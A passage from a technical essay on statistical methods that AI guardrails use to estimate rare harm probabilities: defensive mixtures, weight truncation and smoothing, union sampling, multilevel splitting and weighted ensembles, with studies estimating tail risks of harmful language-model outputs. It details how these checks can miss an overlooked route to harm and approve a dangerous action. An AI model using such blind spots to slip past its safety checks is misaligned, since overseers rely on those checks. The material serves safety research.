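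For a guardrail, the program would draw harmful hypotheses from the prior, simulate data from each, and count how often the sampler recovers the hypothesis that produced the data. It would need to compare this rate with the correct posterior mass, which it can compute exactly if there are few enough hypotheses to list, as with the 1,024 strings in the slot-machine experiment.

Developers could also plant several invented harmful families of hypotheses in the real problem before training. They would set prior times likelihood for each, so that its mass relative to the others is known. After training, the weights of the draws from a planted family with a posterior mass of 0.010 should add up to about 10 in a run of 1,000. If the network sampled the planted families as rarely as it samples the overlooked one, about 18 out of 20 would be absent from any given run. If all 20 appeared, the developers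 could be 95 percent confident of recovering at least 86 percent of families of the same kind. The developers must remove the planted families from the final harm estimate. Whoever tunes the sampler should not know what these families are, or the network may end up good at finding only them.

The phrase "of the same kind" limits what a successful test can show. Developers will tend to plant families they can imagine and easily specify, and a network may find those more easily than families nobody thought of. Yao and colleagues also warn that a method that works on average over simulated data may fail on the data at hand, and that simulated tests do not cover real data that the model describes poorly. They advise treating a failed test as decisive but not taking a pass as a guarantee.

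Scoring outside hypotheses can reveal what the network misses without anyone having to guess it in advance, but only if another source finds it. If the chains, the second network and the people all miss a family of hypotheses, and that family resembles none of the planted ones, every result will show no problem. The results also won't reveal a missing hypothesis that the chosen language cannot express, because it has no posterior probability for any sampler to find.

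## Choosing the proposal and handling very large weights

Even when a guardrail's own draws cannot show whether it has missed a family of hypotheses, it can prevent very large weights by also drawing hypotheses from the posterior or from samplers built for particular types of harm. It can instead keep its proposal and shrink the large weights afterwards, which makes the estimate steadier but usually lower.

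### Adding draws from the posterior

A defensive mixture takes a fixed share *a* of its draws from the posterior and the rest from the skewed proposal. The probability of drawing a hypothesis is then

mixture probability = *a* × posterior + (1 − *a*) × skewed proposal.

This is at least *a* × posterior, so

weight = posterior ÷ mixture probability ≤ posterior ÷ (*a* × posterior) = 1/*a*.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, offered this method in response to a 1983 textbook's warning that importance sampling is risky in many dimensions because nobody could guard against a grossly wrong proposal. The table shows the method's effect in the three-group example, using 1,000 draws and the ordinary estimate.

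| Share from the posterior | Largest weight | Runs that miss the overlooked family | Runs that allow the action | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 34% | 34% | 0.0096 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.0044 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1 | under 0.01% | 4% | 0.0033 |

With a share of 0.1, a single draw from the overlooked family brings the estimate to 0.010, close to the true 0.011. With a share of 0.5, nearly every run includes a draw from the family, but each one adds only 0.002, so the guardrail usually needs three of them to block the action.

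Every weight is divided by the hypothesis's probability under the mixture, whichever sampler drew it, so the program has to compute each hypothesis's probability under both samplers. If it divided by the probability under only the sampler that drew the hypothesis, a hypothesis from the overlooked family would still have a weight of 100 whenever it came from the skewed proposal. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes the general rule, called the balance heuristic, in which the denominator is the average of all the proposals in use.

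Hesterberg proves that, in large samples, taking a share *a* of the draws from the original distribution keeps the variance of the self-normalised estimate to at most 1/*a* times that of plain sampling. He generally sets *a* between 0.1 and 0.5, choosing larger values when the skewed distribution may be poor or the estimate is self-normalised. In one test, he estimated a probability of 0.01 from 40 draws and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Setting *a* to 0.1 cut the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate by a factor of 17 and raised that of the ordinary estimate by only 10 percent.

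Normalised weights have an expected value of one. If they average 0.97 in some run, the sample is slightly unrepresentative, and a program can also adjust the estimate by regressing weight times harm on weight. Hesterberg finds that this helps greatly with many quantities but hardly at all with small probabilities. In his test, it lowered the ordinary estimate's error by about 3 percent. Owen and Zhou extended the idea in 2000 by making a similar adjustment for every component of a mixture.

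### Why the cap matters less when harm is very rare

*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the cap guarantees a bounded variance whenever the quantity being averaged is bounded, as predicted harm is. With weights of at most 1/*a*, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at most *p*/(*a* × *n*), so its relative error is at most

1 ÷ √(*a* × *p* × *n*).

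In the example, with *a* = 0.1, this is 0.95. If both harmful masses were ten thousand times smaller, it would be 95, and the guarantee would be worthless.

The mixture would also stop helping. The overlooked family would have a posterior mass of 0.000001, so taking a tenth of the draws from the posterior would add only 0.0000001 to the chance of drawing the family on each draw. Taking those draws away from the skewed proposal, which draws the family with probability 0.0001, would reduce that chance by 0.00001, a hundred times as much. The share of runs that miss the family would rise slightly, from 90.5 to 91.4 percent.

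For a rare event, the important quantity is the weight divided by *p*, which is the ratio *r* from the discussion of sample size. Taking a share *a* of draws from the whole posterior limits *r* only to 1/(*a* × *p*). Taking a share *b* from the harmful posterior would limit it to 1/*b*, however rare the harm. A guardrail against catastrophes therefore needs a second defensive part that samples harmful hypotheses broadly, in addition to the one that samples the whole posterior.

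### When the defensive part is itself learned

The mixture probability contains the normalised posterior, which the program doesn't know. A Markov chain could supply draws from the posterior but not this number. One way out is to estimate the unknown total first. Another is to use a network trained to imitate the posterior, because the program can compute the probabilities with which the network draws. The cap then becomes

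weight ≤ (1/*a*) × (posterior ÷ network's probability).

If the network gives the overlooked family half its proper mass, then with a share of 0.1, 55 percent of runs miss the family, instead of 34 percent. If the network gives it only 0.0001, the same as the skewed proposal does, the mixture draws it no more often than the skewed proposal alone, and 90.5 percent of runs miss it. Two networks trained in the same way could easily both have this fault.

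The prior is a more independent choice, provided the program can sample from it. In the lawn example, the ratio of posterior to prior is highest for the sprinkler, at 0.80/0.20 = 4, so no weight could exceed 4/*a*. This ratio equals the likelihood of a hypothesis divided by the average likelihood under the prior. But with thousands of observations, it can be so large for the hypotheses that fit best that the cap on the weights is too high to be useful.

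Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, work out how errors in a learned proposal carry over to the estimate. They consider a program that uses *N* pilot draws to build the proposal and then makes *n* draws from it. Without a defensive part, the average absolute error of the ordinary estimate is at most

(*S*/√*n*) × (1 + (4*nD*)^(1/3))^(3/2),

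where *S* is the square root of the posterior average of *h*², and *D* is the absolute difference between the proposal and the posterior, added up over all hypotheses and averaged over pilot samples. As *n* grows, this bound levels off at 2*S*√*D* instead of falling to zero. For the running example's proposal, *S* is 0.105 and *D* is 0.998, so the bound never goes below 0.21, nineteen times the harm probability.

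They also show that no general bound of order 1/√*n* is possible. Their counterexample has a target with two equally large peaks. With some small probability, all *N* pilot draws come from the same peak, and the learned proposal then puts very little probability on the other. For every *n*, they can make the peaks narrow enough that the average error stays above a fixed amount.

Adding a defensive part to the proposal, in which a share δ of the draws comes from a fixed distribution with sufficiently heavy tails, restores the usual rate. The average error is at most σ/√*n*, where σ² is the sum of three terms. The first is the variance of predicted harm under the posterior. The second grows with the error of the learned part and is divided by δ, so a larger share protects more against that error. The third grows with δ because the fixed distribution is a poor match for the posterior.

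Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues suggest balancing the two by reducing the share slowly as the pilot sample grows. They tested this on a one-dimensional problem, using a share of 0.5 × *N*^(−1/5) for *N* pilot draws, or 17 percent when *N* is 200. The learned proposal alone gave unstable estimates when it put too little probability in the tails, while the mixture remained reliable. In theory, the extra error for proposals built by smoothing the pilot draws shrinks much more slowly in many dimensions, at best with the tenth root of *N* in one dimension and the 208th root in a hundred. The bounds also assume that the defensive distribution is known exactly, so they guarantee nothing if the defensive part is a network that gives too little probability to the same regions as the proposal.

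### What the skewed part should aim for

The ideal proposal for drawing harmful hypotheses is the harmful posterior, which nobody knows in advance. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, ask which proposal does best in the worst case when the target is known only to belong to some class of distributions. They judge a proposal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the proposal, which roughly determines how many draws are needed. Under certain conditions, the proposal with the smallest worst-case divergence is the member of the class closest to a chosen reference distribution.

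Suppose the reference is the posterior, and the class contains every distribution under which predicted harm averages at least one half. The closest member is then

posterior × exp(β × *h*), rescaled to sum to one,

with β just large enough to reach that average. If every hypothesis predicts certain harm or none, this multiplies the mass of all harmful hypotheses by the same factor. Half the draws are then harmful, as in the best proposal for a self-normalised estimate. The result requires a reference that doesn't concentrate probability on single points, and Cérou and colleagues give a counterexample with only two possible outcomes. For hypotheses written as text, it is therefore a guide and not a guarantee. It does suggest a training reward that depends on harm only through this factor, with no bonus for the kinds of harm that are easiest to find. The network could still fail to learn the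 distribution that such a reward describes.

### Sampling from a list of known harms

Developers can avoid relying on one network to find every kind of harm if they list the kinds in advance. Owen and colleagues study a sampler for this case. It needs the probability of each type of harm and a way of drawing hypotheses that predict that type. For each draw, the program

1. picks a type with probability proportional to that type's own probability;
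2. draws a hypothesis from the posterior restricted to that type;
3. counts how many of the listed types the hypothesis predicts, and calls this number *s*.

The estimate is the average of 1/*s* multiplied by the sum of the types' probabilities. Dividing by *s* corrects for hypotheses that the sum counts more than once.

Suppose an action could cause a fire with probability 0.006 and a flood with probability 0.007, and hypotheses with a posterior mass of 0.002 predict both. The probability of at least one harm is 0.011, but the two probabilities add up to 0.013. Hypotheses that predict both make up 0.004/0.013 = 30.8 percent of the draws. If *s* is the number of these harms a hypothesis predicts, the average of 1/*s* is 0.692 + 0.308/2 = 0.846. Multiplying the sum by this average gives 0.013 × 0.846 = 0.011, the probability of at least one harm.

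If no draw happens to predict both, the estimate is simply the sum, 0.013. This is the sampler's main attraction for a guardrail. Most rare-event methods return zero, or something close to it, when a run misses the important cases. Here a run that misses the overlaps gives an estimate that is slightly too high. With *J* types, the estimate always lies between the sum and the sum divided by *J*, and the true probability lies in the same range. The relative error is at most

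√((*J* + 1/*J* − 2) ÷ (4*n*)),

which for 1,000 draws is 4.5 percent with ten types and 16 percent with a hundred. The method also works when hypotheses give harm probabilities between zero and one, because the program can average *h*/*s* instead of 1/*s*.

Owen and colleagues compared the union sampler with two other methods on 200 problems in 20 to 500 dimensions, where overlaps were rare, so the answer was close to the sum. The union sampler's estimates were always close. Those from a standard program for such calculations were usually too low and occasionally too high by orders of magnitude. The third method, which searches in random directions, usually gave estimates below the probability of the single most likely event, in one case by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

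The sampler's reported error can still be too low. In a model of a European power grid, none of 10,000 draws contained two failures at once, so the reported standard error was exactly zero. The true share of draws with simultaneous failures could have been as high as 3 in 10,000, though this would have changed the estimate by less than 0.02%.

The sampler's inputs would be harder to obtain for a guardrail. The power-grid model had normally distributed inputs, so Owen and colleagues could compute the probability of each failure directly. For hypotheses about the world, the program would have to estimate the posterior mass of each type of harm, which is itself a small probability. If those estimates are too low, the answer will be too low as well. The protection also covers only the types of harm on the list. In the running example, every run would return exactly 0.011 if the list contained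 both harmful families with their correct masses, but exactly 0.001, with a reported error of zero, if it contained only the familiar one.

### Shrinking the largest weights

Truncation reduces large weights after sampling by replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself. Vehtari and colleagues describe a version that Ionides proposed in 2008, with a limit of √*n* times the average weight. This version guarantees a finite variance, and because the limit rises with *n*, the estimate still converges to the right answer under weak conditions. However, truncation makes the largest weights too small.

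Truncation can only lower the ordinary estimate, but it can move the self-normalised estimate in either direction, depending on which hypotheses have the large weights. Truncating the weights of harmless hypotheses shrinks the denominator and raises the estimate, while truncating those of harmful hypotheses lowers it. In the running example, the overlooked harmful family has the largest weights, so truncation makes the action look safer.

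When a run of 1,000 draws finds that family once, the average weight is 1.09 and the limit is 31.6 × 1.09 = 34.4. The limit cuts the weight of 100 to 34.4, which lowers the self-normalised estimate from 0.093 to 0.035. The average estimate over all possible runs falls from 0.0101 to 0.0044, which is below the threshold of 0.005.

Truncation reduces the root mean squared error from 0.029 to 0.013. It doesn't change the decision in any single run, since 0.035 is still above the threshold. It becomes a problem when someone averages many runs to be careful. The average settles at 0.0044 instead of 0.0101, so the guardrail allows an action it would have blocked without truncation. Putting all the draws into one large run avoids this, because at about 10,000 draws the limit reaches 100 and no longer affects the family.

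Pareto smoothing is usually gentler than truncation. The program fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the *M* largest weights, as it does to estimate the tail index. It then replaces those weights, from smallest to largest, with the fitted distribution's quantiles at 0.5/*M*, 1.5/*M*, and so on, and caps the results at the largest original weight. In a test with infinite-variance weights, Vehtari and colleagues found that unmodified estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, while truncated and smoothed estimates were more stable. Smoothing had less bias than truncation when the tail was heavy, because it spreads out the largest weights instead of setting them all to one value.

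Smoothing works much less well in the running example. With 1,000 draws, the program smooths the 94 largest weights. In a run that finds the overlooked family once, 93 of these belong to ordinary hypotheses and lie close to 2, assuming as before that weights within a group vary over a range 5 percent wide. Those 93 mostly determine the fitted tail, whose expected largest value is only about 2.2. Smoothing therefore reduces the overlooked family's weight from 100 to 2.2 and the estimate to 0.003. The guardrail then allows the action, which it would have refused with the raw weights. About 95 percent of the runs that find the family find it only once, so smoothing raises the share of wrong decisions from 90.5 percent to at least 99.5 percent. As before, only the tail index for weight times harm gives a warning.

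A third method, the median of means, divides the draws into blocks, computes an estimate from each and takes the median. A few extreme draws can spoil only a few blocks, so the median stays stable even when weights have very heavy tails. But a rare family also appears in only a few blocks. With ten blocks of 100 draws, the median moves only if at least five blocks include the overlooked family, which happens about once in 40 million runs. Missing the family is consistent with the method's guarantee, which is only that the error will probably be within some multiple of the true standard error. An estimate of 0.001 is off by only 0.010 here, while the true standard error is 0.032.

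The table applies each method to the same 1,000 draws, one of them from the overlooked family.

| Method | Estimate (true value 0.011) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified weights | 0.093 | Block |
| Truncation | 0.035 | Block |
| Pareto smoothing | 0.003 | Allow |
| Median of ten block means | 0.001 | Allow |

Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues prefer to leave the weights unchanged and put a lower limit on the denominator of the self-normalised estimate. The limit takes effect only when the sum of the weights is unusually small, so it rarely introduces bias, but the bias is again downward.

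All these methods work better with a better proposal. If half the draws came from the posterior, the largest weight would be 2 and truncation would have no effect. Each of ten blocks of 1,000 draws would contain about five from the overlooked family, and the median of the block estimates would be close to 0.011.

### A test on language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture proposal to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. One model answered 1.6 percent of harmful requests harmfully when it gave a single answer to each and always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

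Their proposal combines the original model with an altered version that gives harmful answers more often. Both versions assign an exact probability to any text, so the weights are normalised and the ordinary estimate applies. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven, because it moves the proposal further from the original model.

Angell and colleagues balanced the two with the cross-entropy method. They generated answers under randomly chosen settings and had another model judge which were harmful. They then selected the settings that gave the harmful answers the highest average log-probability, with each answer weighted to undo the skew. This minimises an estimate of the divergence *L*. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used one proposal per model for all of them. For every model, the tuned proposal had the lowest error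 of those they compared. The choice could only reflect the kinds of harmful answer that the trial settings produced.

The main test covered 313 harmful requests and five models. Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

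Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities at each token (a word or part of a word), which protects less against very large weights than a defensive mixture of whole answers would. If the original model has a share *a* at every token, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/*a*, so the weight of an answer of *T* tokens is at most (1/*a*)^*T*. With a share of one half and 100 tokens, that limit is about 10³⁰. Choosing one model at random for the whole answer, and weighting by the combined probability, would keep the limit at 2.

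The comparison also left out every request for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, that was 82 percent of the requests. The probability of harm could be as high as 0.0003 and still produce no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so plain sampling could not show whether a much lower estimate was right. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but a proposal that missed the main way a model goes wrong could produce equally low figures. Angell and colleagues checked some of the highest estimates by sampling from the original model on reworded requests that the method had rated as most dangerous. Harmful answers appeared within fewer samples, as expected, but this check can't identify requests whose estimates are too low.

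Hypotheses would be harder to sample than a model's answers, because a guardrail can't draw directly from its posterior or compute a hypothesis's exact probability under it. Angell and colleagues could do both for answers because their target distribution was the original model itself.

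## Reaching rare harmful hypotheses in stages by multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches rare hypotheses without a skewed proposal. The program starts with ordinary draws from the posterior, keeps those that come closest to predicting harm, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this until many of the copies are harmful. It estimates the probability of harm from the fraction that survives each round, so it doesn't need importance weights. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris about particles crossing a nuclear shield. Kahn and Harris credited the idea to von Neumann.

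### The algorithm

For hypotheses, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 hypotheses from the posterior and compute the harm that each predicts.
2. Choose a level, such as 0.01. Discard every hypothesis that predicts harm at or below it, and record the fraction that survives.
3. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are 1,000 hypotheses again.
4. Move each copy several steps with a Markov chain. At each step the chain proposes a small change, and rejects it if predicted harm would fall to the level or below. Otherwise it accepts the change with probability min(1, *R*), where *R* is prior × likelihood after the change divided by prior × likelihood before it.
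5. Raise the level and go back to step 2, stopping after the highest level.

If the surviving fractions are 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12, their product is about 0.00012. This product estimates the total posterior probability of the hypotheses above the last level, because each fraction estimates the probability that a hypothesis passes one level given that it passed the previous one.

Without step 4, the copies would be identical, and none could predict more harm than the worst of the first 1,000 draws. The acceptance rule is for a chain that is as likely to propose a change as its reversal. It preserves the conditioned posterior, which is the posterior restricted to hypotheses above the current level, so copies that start as draws from that distribution are still draws from it after they move.

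A guardrail needs the average predicted harm, and the tail probabilities add up to it:

harm probability = integral, for *u* from 0 to 1, of the posterior probability that predicted harm exceeds *u*.

A hypothesis that predicts harm of 0.60 counts towards the tail at every *u* below 0.60, so it contributes 0.60 times its posterior probability to the integral, as it should. In the lawn example, every hypothesis with any posterior probability predicts harm above *u* when *u* is below 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.02, only rain and the burst pipe do, with a combined probability of 0.20. Between 0.02 and 0.60, only the pipe does, with a probability of 0.05. The integral is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.58 × 0.05 = 0.041.

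The same sum takes less work to compute from the hypotheses discarded in each round and those that survive the last. With levels at 0.01 and 0.02, the first round discards the sprinkler, which contributes 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. The second discards rain, which has three quarters of the remaining 0.20 probability and contributes 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.003. The pipe survives both rounds and contributes 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030. A program can therefore record the average harm of the hypotheses it discards at each level and multiply it by their total probability.

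### The cost of four levels

Suppose harmful hypotheses have a total probability of 0.0001, and a tenth of the hypotheses that reach each of four levels pass it. In the ideal case, the 1,000 hypotheses in each round are independent draws from the conditioned posterior. The surviving fraction in each round then has a relative variance (variance divided by the squared true value) of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Small relative variances approximately add when independent estimates are multiplied, so the product has a relative variance of about 4 × 0.009 = 0.036 and a relative error of about 19 percent. Plain sampling has a relative variance of about 1/(*n* × *p*), so it would need about 278,000 draws to match that error.

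Splitting uses only 4,000 hypotheses here, but 3,000 of them are copies that the chain must move. With 10 steps per copy, the program examines 31,000 hypotheses, a ninth as many as plain sampling. With 92 steps per copy, it examines about as many as plain sampling. Each step also takes more computation than a plain draw, because the acceptance rule requires the likelihood of all the data under the changed hypothesis.

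The advantage of splitting over plain sampling grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. A probability of 0.00000001 takes eight such levels, and the relative error rises only to 27 percent. Plain sampling would need 1.4 billion draws to match that error, while splitting with 92 steps per copy would examine about 645,000 hypotheses.

### Adaptive levels and annealing

A level fixed in advance may be so high that no hypothesis passes it, which makes the estimate zero. Adaptive splitting avoids this by choosing each level from the current scores, for instance so that nine in ten hypotheses fall at or below it. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) also describes the extreme version, which replaces only the lowest-scoring member each time. In the ideal case its relative error is √(−log *p* / *N*), where *N* is the number of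 members. For *p* = 0.0001 and *N* = 1,000 that is 9.6 percent, half the error of the four-level version, but it requires about three times as many copies.

Choosing a level from the same sample that is then tested against it can slightly bias the estimate. Rolland and Simonnet note that, in the ideal case for fixed objects such as hypotheses, the bias is upward and shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that, for processes a computer simulates step by step, adaptive splitting can be exactly unbiased for any score and any number of copies.

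Their proof requires the program to discard every member tied for the lowest score and to count them all when it computes the surviving fraction. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that discarded only one at a time, on an event with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. Ties would occur constantly in a guardrail, because so many hypotheses predict exactly zero harm.

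Annealing replaces the sharp levels with a gradual change of distribution. The program might sample from posterior × exp(β × score), starting at β = 0 and raising β in small increments. At each increment Δβ, it multiplies every hypothesis's weight by exp(Δβ × score). When the weights become too uneven, it resamples by copying hypotheses in proportion to their weights and giving every copy the average weight. It then moves the copies with a Markov chain. This scheme is called sequential Monte Carlo, and splitting is the special case in which each new weight is zero or one. Subedi and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to steer their climate model, resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below a chosen fraction of the number of samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the version with adaptive levels to language models, using a series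 of increasingly severe events.

Annealing can also help a guardrail that cannot reliably draw from the posterior. The guardrail can start from the prior and multiply by the likelihood raised to a power that rises gradually from zero to one. Once the power reaches one, the hypotheses follow the posterior, and the product of the average weights estimates the total of prior × likelihood (0.20 for the lawn). The guardrail can then start raising the level of harm.

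### When a run misses a route to harm

In the three-group example, every hypothesis predicts either certain harm or none, so the level of predicted harm provides no intermediate steps for splitting. The program needs a finer score that crosses a known limit exactly when a hypothesis predicts harm. Suppose the proposed action heats a tank, which bursts if the pressure exceeds a limit, and the score is the predicted pressure. In the familiar harmful family, a valve is stuck. Hypotheses in which it is slightly stuck predict slightly raised pressure, so the chain can move through them toward hypotheses that predict a burst. In the overlooked family, a chemical reaction bursts the tank, but the pressure stays normal if any one condition for the reaction is missing.

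If both families are a hundred times rarer than before, with masses of 0.00001 for the stuck valve and 0.0001 for the reaction, the true harm probability is 0.00011. The first level discards every hypothesis in which the reaction nearly happens, so the chain can no longer reach the reaction by small changes without passing through a hypothesis it must reject. A run can then include the reaction only if the reaction appeared among the first 1,000 draws, and in 90.5 percent of runs it did not. Those runs pass through five levels to reach the stuck valve and return about 0.00001, one eleventh of the true value, with an apparent relative error of about 21 percent.

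If the first draws include the reaction once, it passes every level and its copies take over the population. The estimate is then about 0.001, which is nine times too high. If the levels are fixed in advance, the estimate is still unbiased, even with a useless score, because neither copying survivors at random nor moving them with a chain that preserves the conditioned posterior changes what the population represents on average. But for a family that the score does not lead to, splitting is no better than the plain sample it starts from.

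Bréhier and colleagues measured this effect, known as apparent bias, by simulating a particle that random forces push around a two-dimensional landscape. The particle starts near one deep valley, and each run estimates the chance that it reaches another before falling back. Two channels connect the valleys. Each run used 100 copies of the particle. The table compares two scores, with 4 million runs for each, and its percentages are shares of the runs that gave a nonzero estimate.

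| | Score: distance from the start | Score: horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found only the upper channel | 51% | 0.05% |
| Their average estimate | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Runs that found only the lower channel | 47% | 98% |
| Their average estimate | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all runs | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The upper channel accounts for about 70 percent of the probability. With horizontal position as the score, nearly every run misses that channel and gives an estimate less than a third of the true value, while about one run in 2,000 gives an estimate about 3,000 times too high. A set of 100 runs has a 95 percent chance of including none of these overestimates. Even over 4 million runs, the confidence interval for the upper channel's contribution was about a hundred times as wide as with the other score.

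The better score returned zero in 28 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for the other score, so a method that rarely returns zero may still be the worse one.

At a lower temperature, when Bréhier and colleagues removed the largest 1,000 of 6 million estimates made with a third score, the average fell from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9.1 × 10⁻¹². At a still lower temperature, the three scores' confidence intervals did not overlap even after 6 million runs. The cause appears to be the number of routes between the valleys. In a second experiment, four scores performed about equally well when there was one route, but with two routes and a similar probability, the estimates made with horizontal position as the score fluctuated much more than the others.

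The ideal score is the probability of reaching the event from the current state, which is what the program is trying to estimate. Rolland and Simonnet found that with poorer scores, the variance can peak sharply at certain settings and the estimates can converge much more slowly than usual as the number of copies grows. Both problems disappeared with the ideal score. Even with that score, a run with too few copies usually underestimates the probability. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and ten copies, the formulas for the ideal case give a median estimate of about 0.3 times the true value.

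Bréhier and colleagues recommend running the method with several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. Since every score gives the right answer on average, a lasting disagreement means that at least one has had too few runs. For the tank, a second score could count how many of the reaction's conditions hold, but only if someone already suspected the reaction. If the runs miss the same route to harm under every score, the estimates will still agree.

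### Slow chains

The 19 percent error applies if the copies become independent in each round. If the chain never moved, splitting would be equivalent to plain sampling with 1,000 draws, which would usually return zero. Suppose the chain moves a little, and 1,000 copies give only as much information as 100 independent hypotheses in each round after the first. The relative variance is then 0.009 for the first level and 0.09 for each of the other three, which gives a relative error of 53 percent.

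One sign of trouble is that the final copies descend from few ancestors. In one run, Bréhier and colleagues found that all 20 final paths descended from two. A program can count ancestors without extra computation, and can also check how soon a copy's score stops resembling its earlier values. If no copy has entered a route, neither check will reveal it, and the surviving fractions will still look normal.

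### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried these methods on language models, where they can sometimes measure the true probability by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how likely a model is, given random input text, to rate one particular token as the most probable next one. They compared importance sampling over inputs with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. In the small models they tested, the two importance samplers had lower average losses (2.2 to 3.3) than the best extrapolation method (3.8 to 4.9).

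These scores flattered methods that return zero. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability *p*,

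loss = *p*^(α − 2) × integral of |*t* − *p*| ÷ (*t* + ε)^α, for *t* between the estimate and *p*.

The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same whether *p* is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Dividing by a power of *t* makes errors towards zero more expensive, and a larger α strengthens this. Ignoring ε, the costs of a tenfold error are:

| α | Underestimate | Overestimate |
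|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 283.5 | 0.16 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. For any α, reporting a known probability gives the lowest loss, so deliberately exaggerating it does not help.

They used it to test a form of adaptive splitting that works on activations instead of text. The score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest other token. Each run uses 2,000 sets of activations. At each level, it keeps the top 40 percent, copies them, and moves the copies 900 steps with a Markov chain. Keeping 40 percent each time, it takes about 23 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. The tests covered models of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, with target tokens that had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind.

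The main rival was Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method. It splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which tends to give estimates that are too high. Average losses were as follows:

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Extrapolation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
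| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting did better, or about as well, when both kinds of error were penalized equally (α = 1.5). The ranking reversed at α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more. There, the penalty is about 990 for an estimate a thousand times too low and about 6 for one a thousand times too high, so a few severe underestimates dominate the average. The importance samplers, which often returned zero, did far worse than both methods at either setting. Splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain than it appears in the table. The reference value for a probability of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four occurrences, and splitting no longer won consistently when Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable targets.

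Little of its severe underestimation was due to chance. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for each of 264 targets, and variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2 percent of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. A guardrail that repeated the calculation would therefore have produced similar wrong estimates each time. The chain also appeared to mix well, since scores stopped resembling earlier values within 9 to 13 steps.

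The starting distribution was probably the cause. The method samples from a distribution fitted to 65,536 sets of real activations, and the fit can be poor in the tails. On the hardest kind of input, a bell curve gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92 percent of the targets. The heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose reduced this to 8 percent, and an even heavier-tailed one reduced it to zero, though each comparison had only 12 targets. A guardrail that starts splitting from a network's approximation of the posterior runs the same risk.

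### Keeping several routes open

Splitting discards everything below the level, whereas weighted ensemble sampling keeps some members at every stage of progress and adjusts their weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to partly written answers. All the answers start with equal weight. At each checkpoint, the program sorts them into groups and makes about the same number of copies from each occupied group, choosing members in proportion to their weight. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its copies. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end, and it is unbiased however the answers are grouped.

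Liu and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often one opening led to a toxic story. About a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 14,336 samples per run.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs returning zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% |
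| Groups by toxicity so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Groups by internal activations, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

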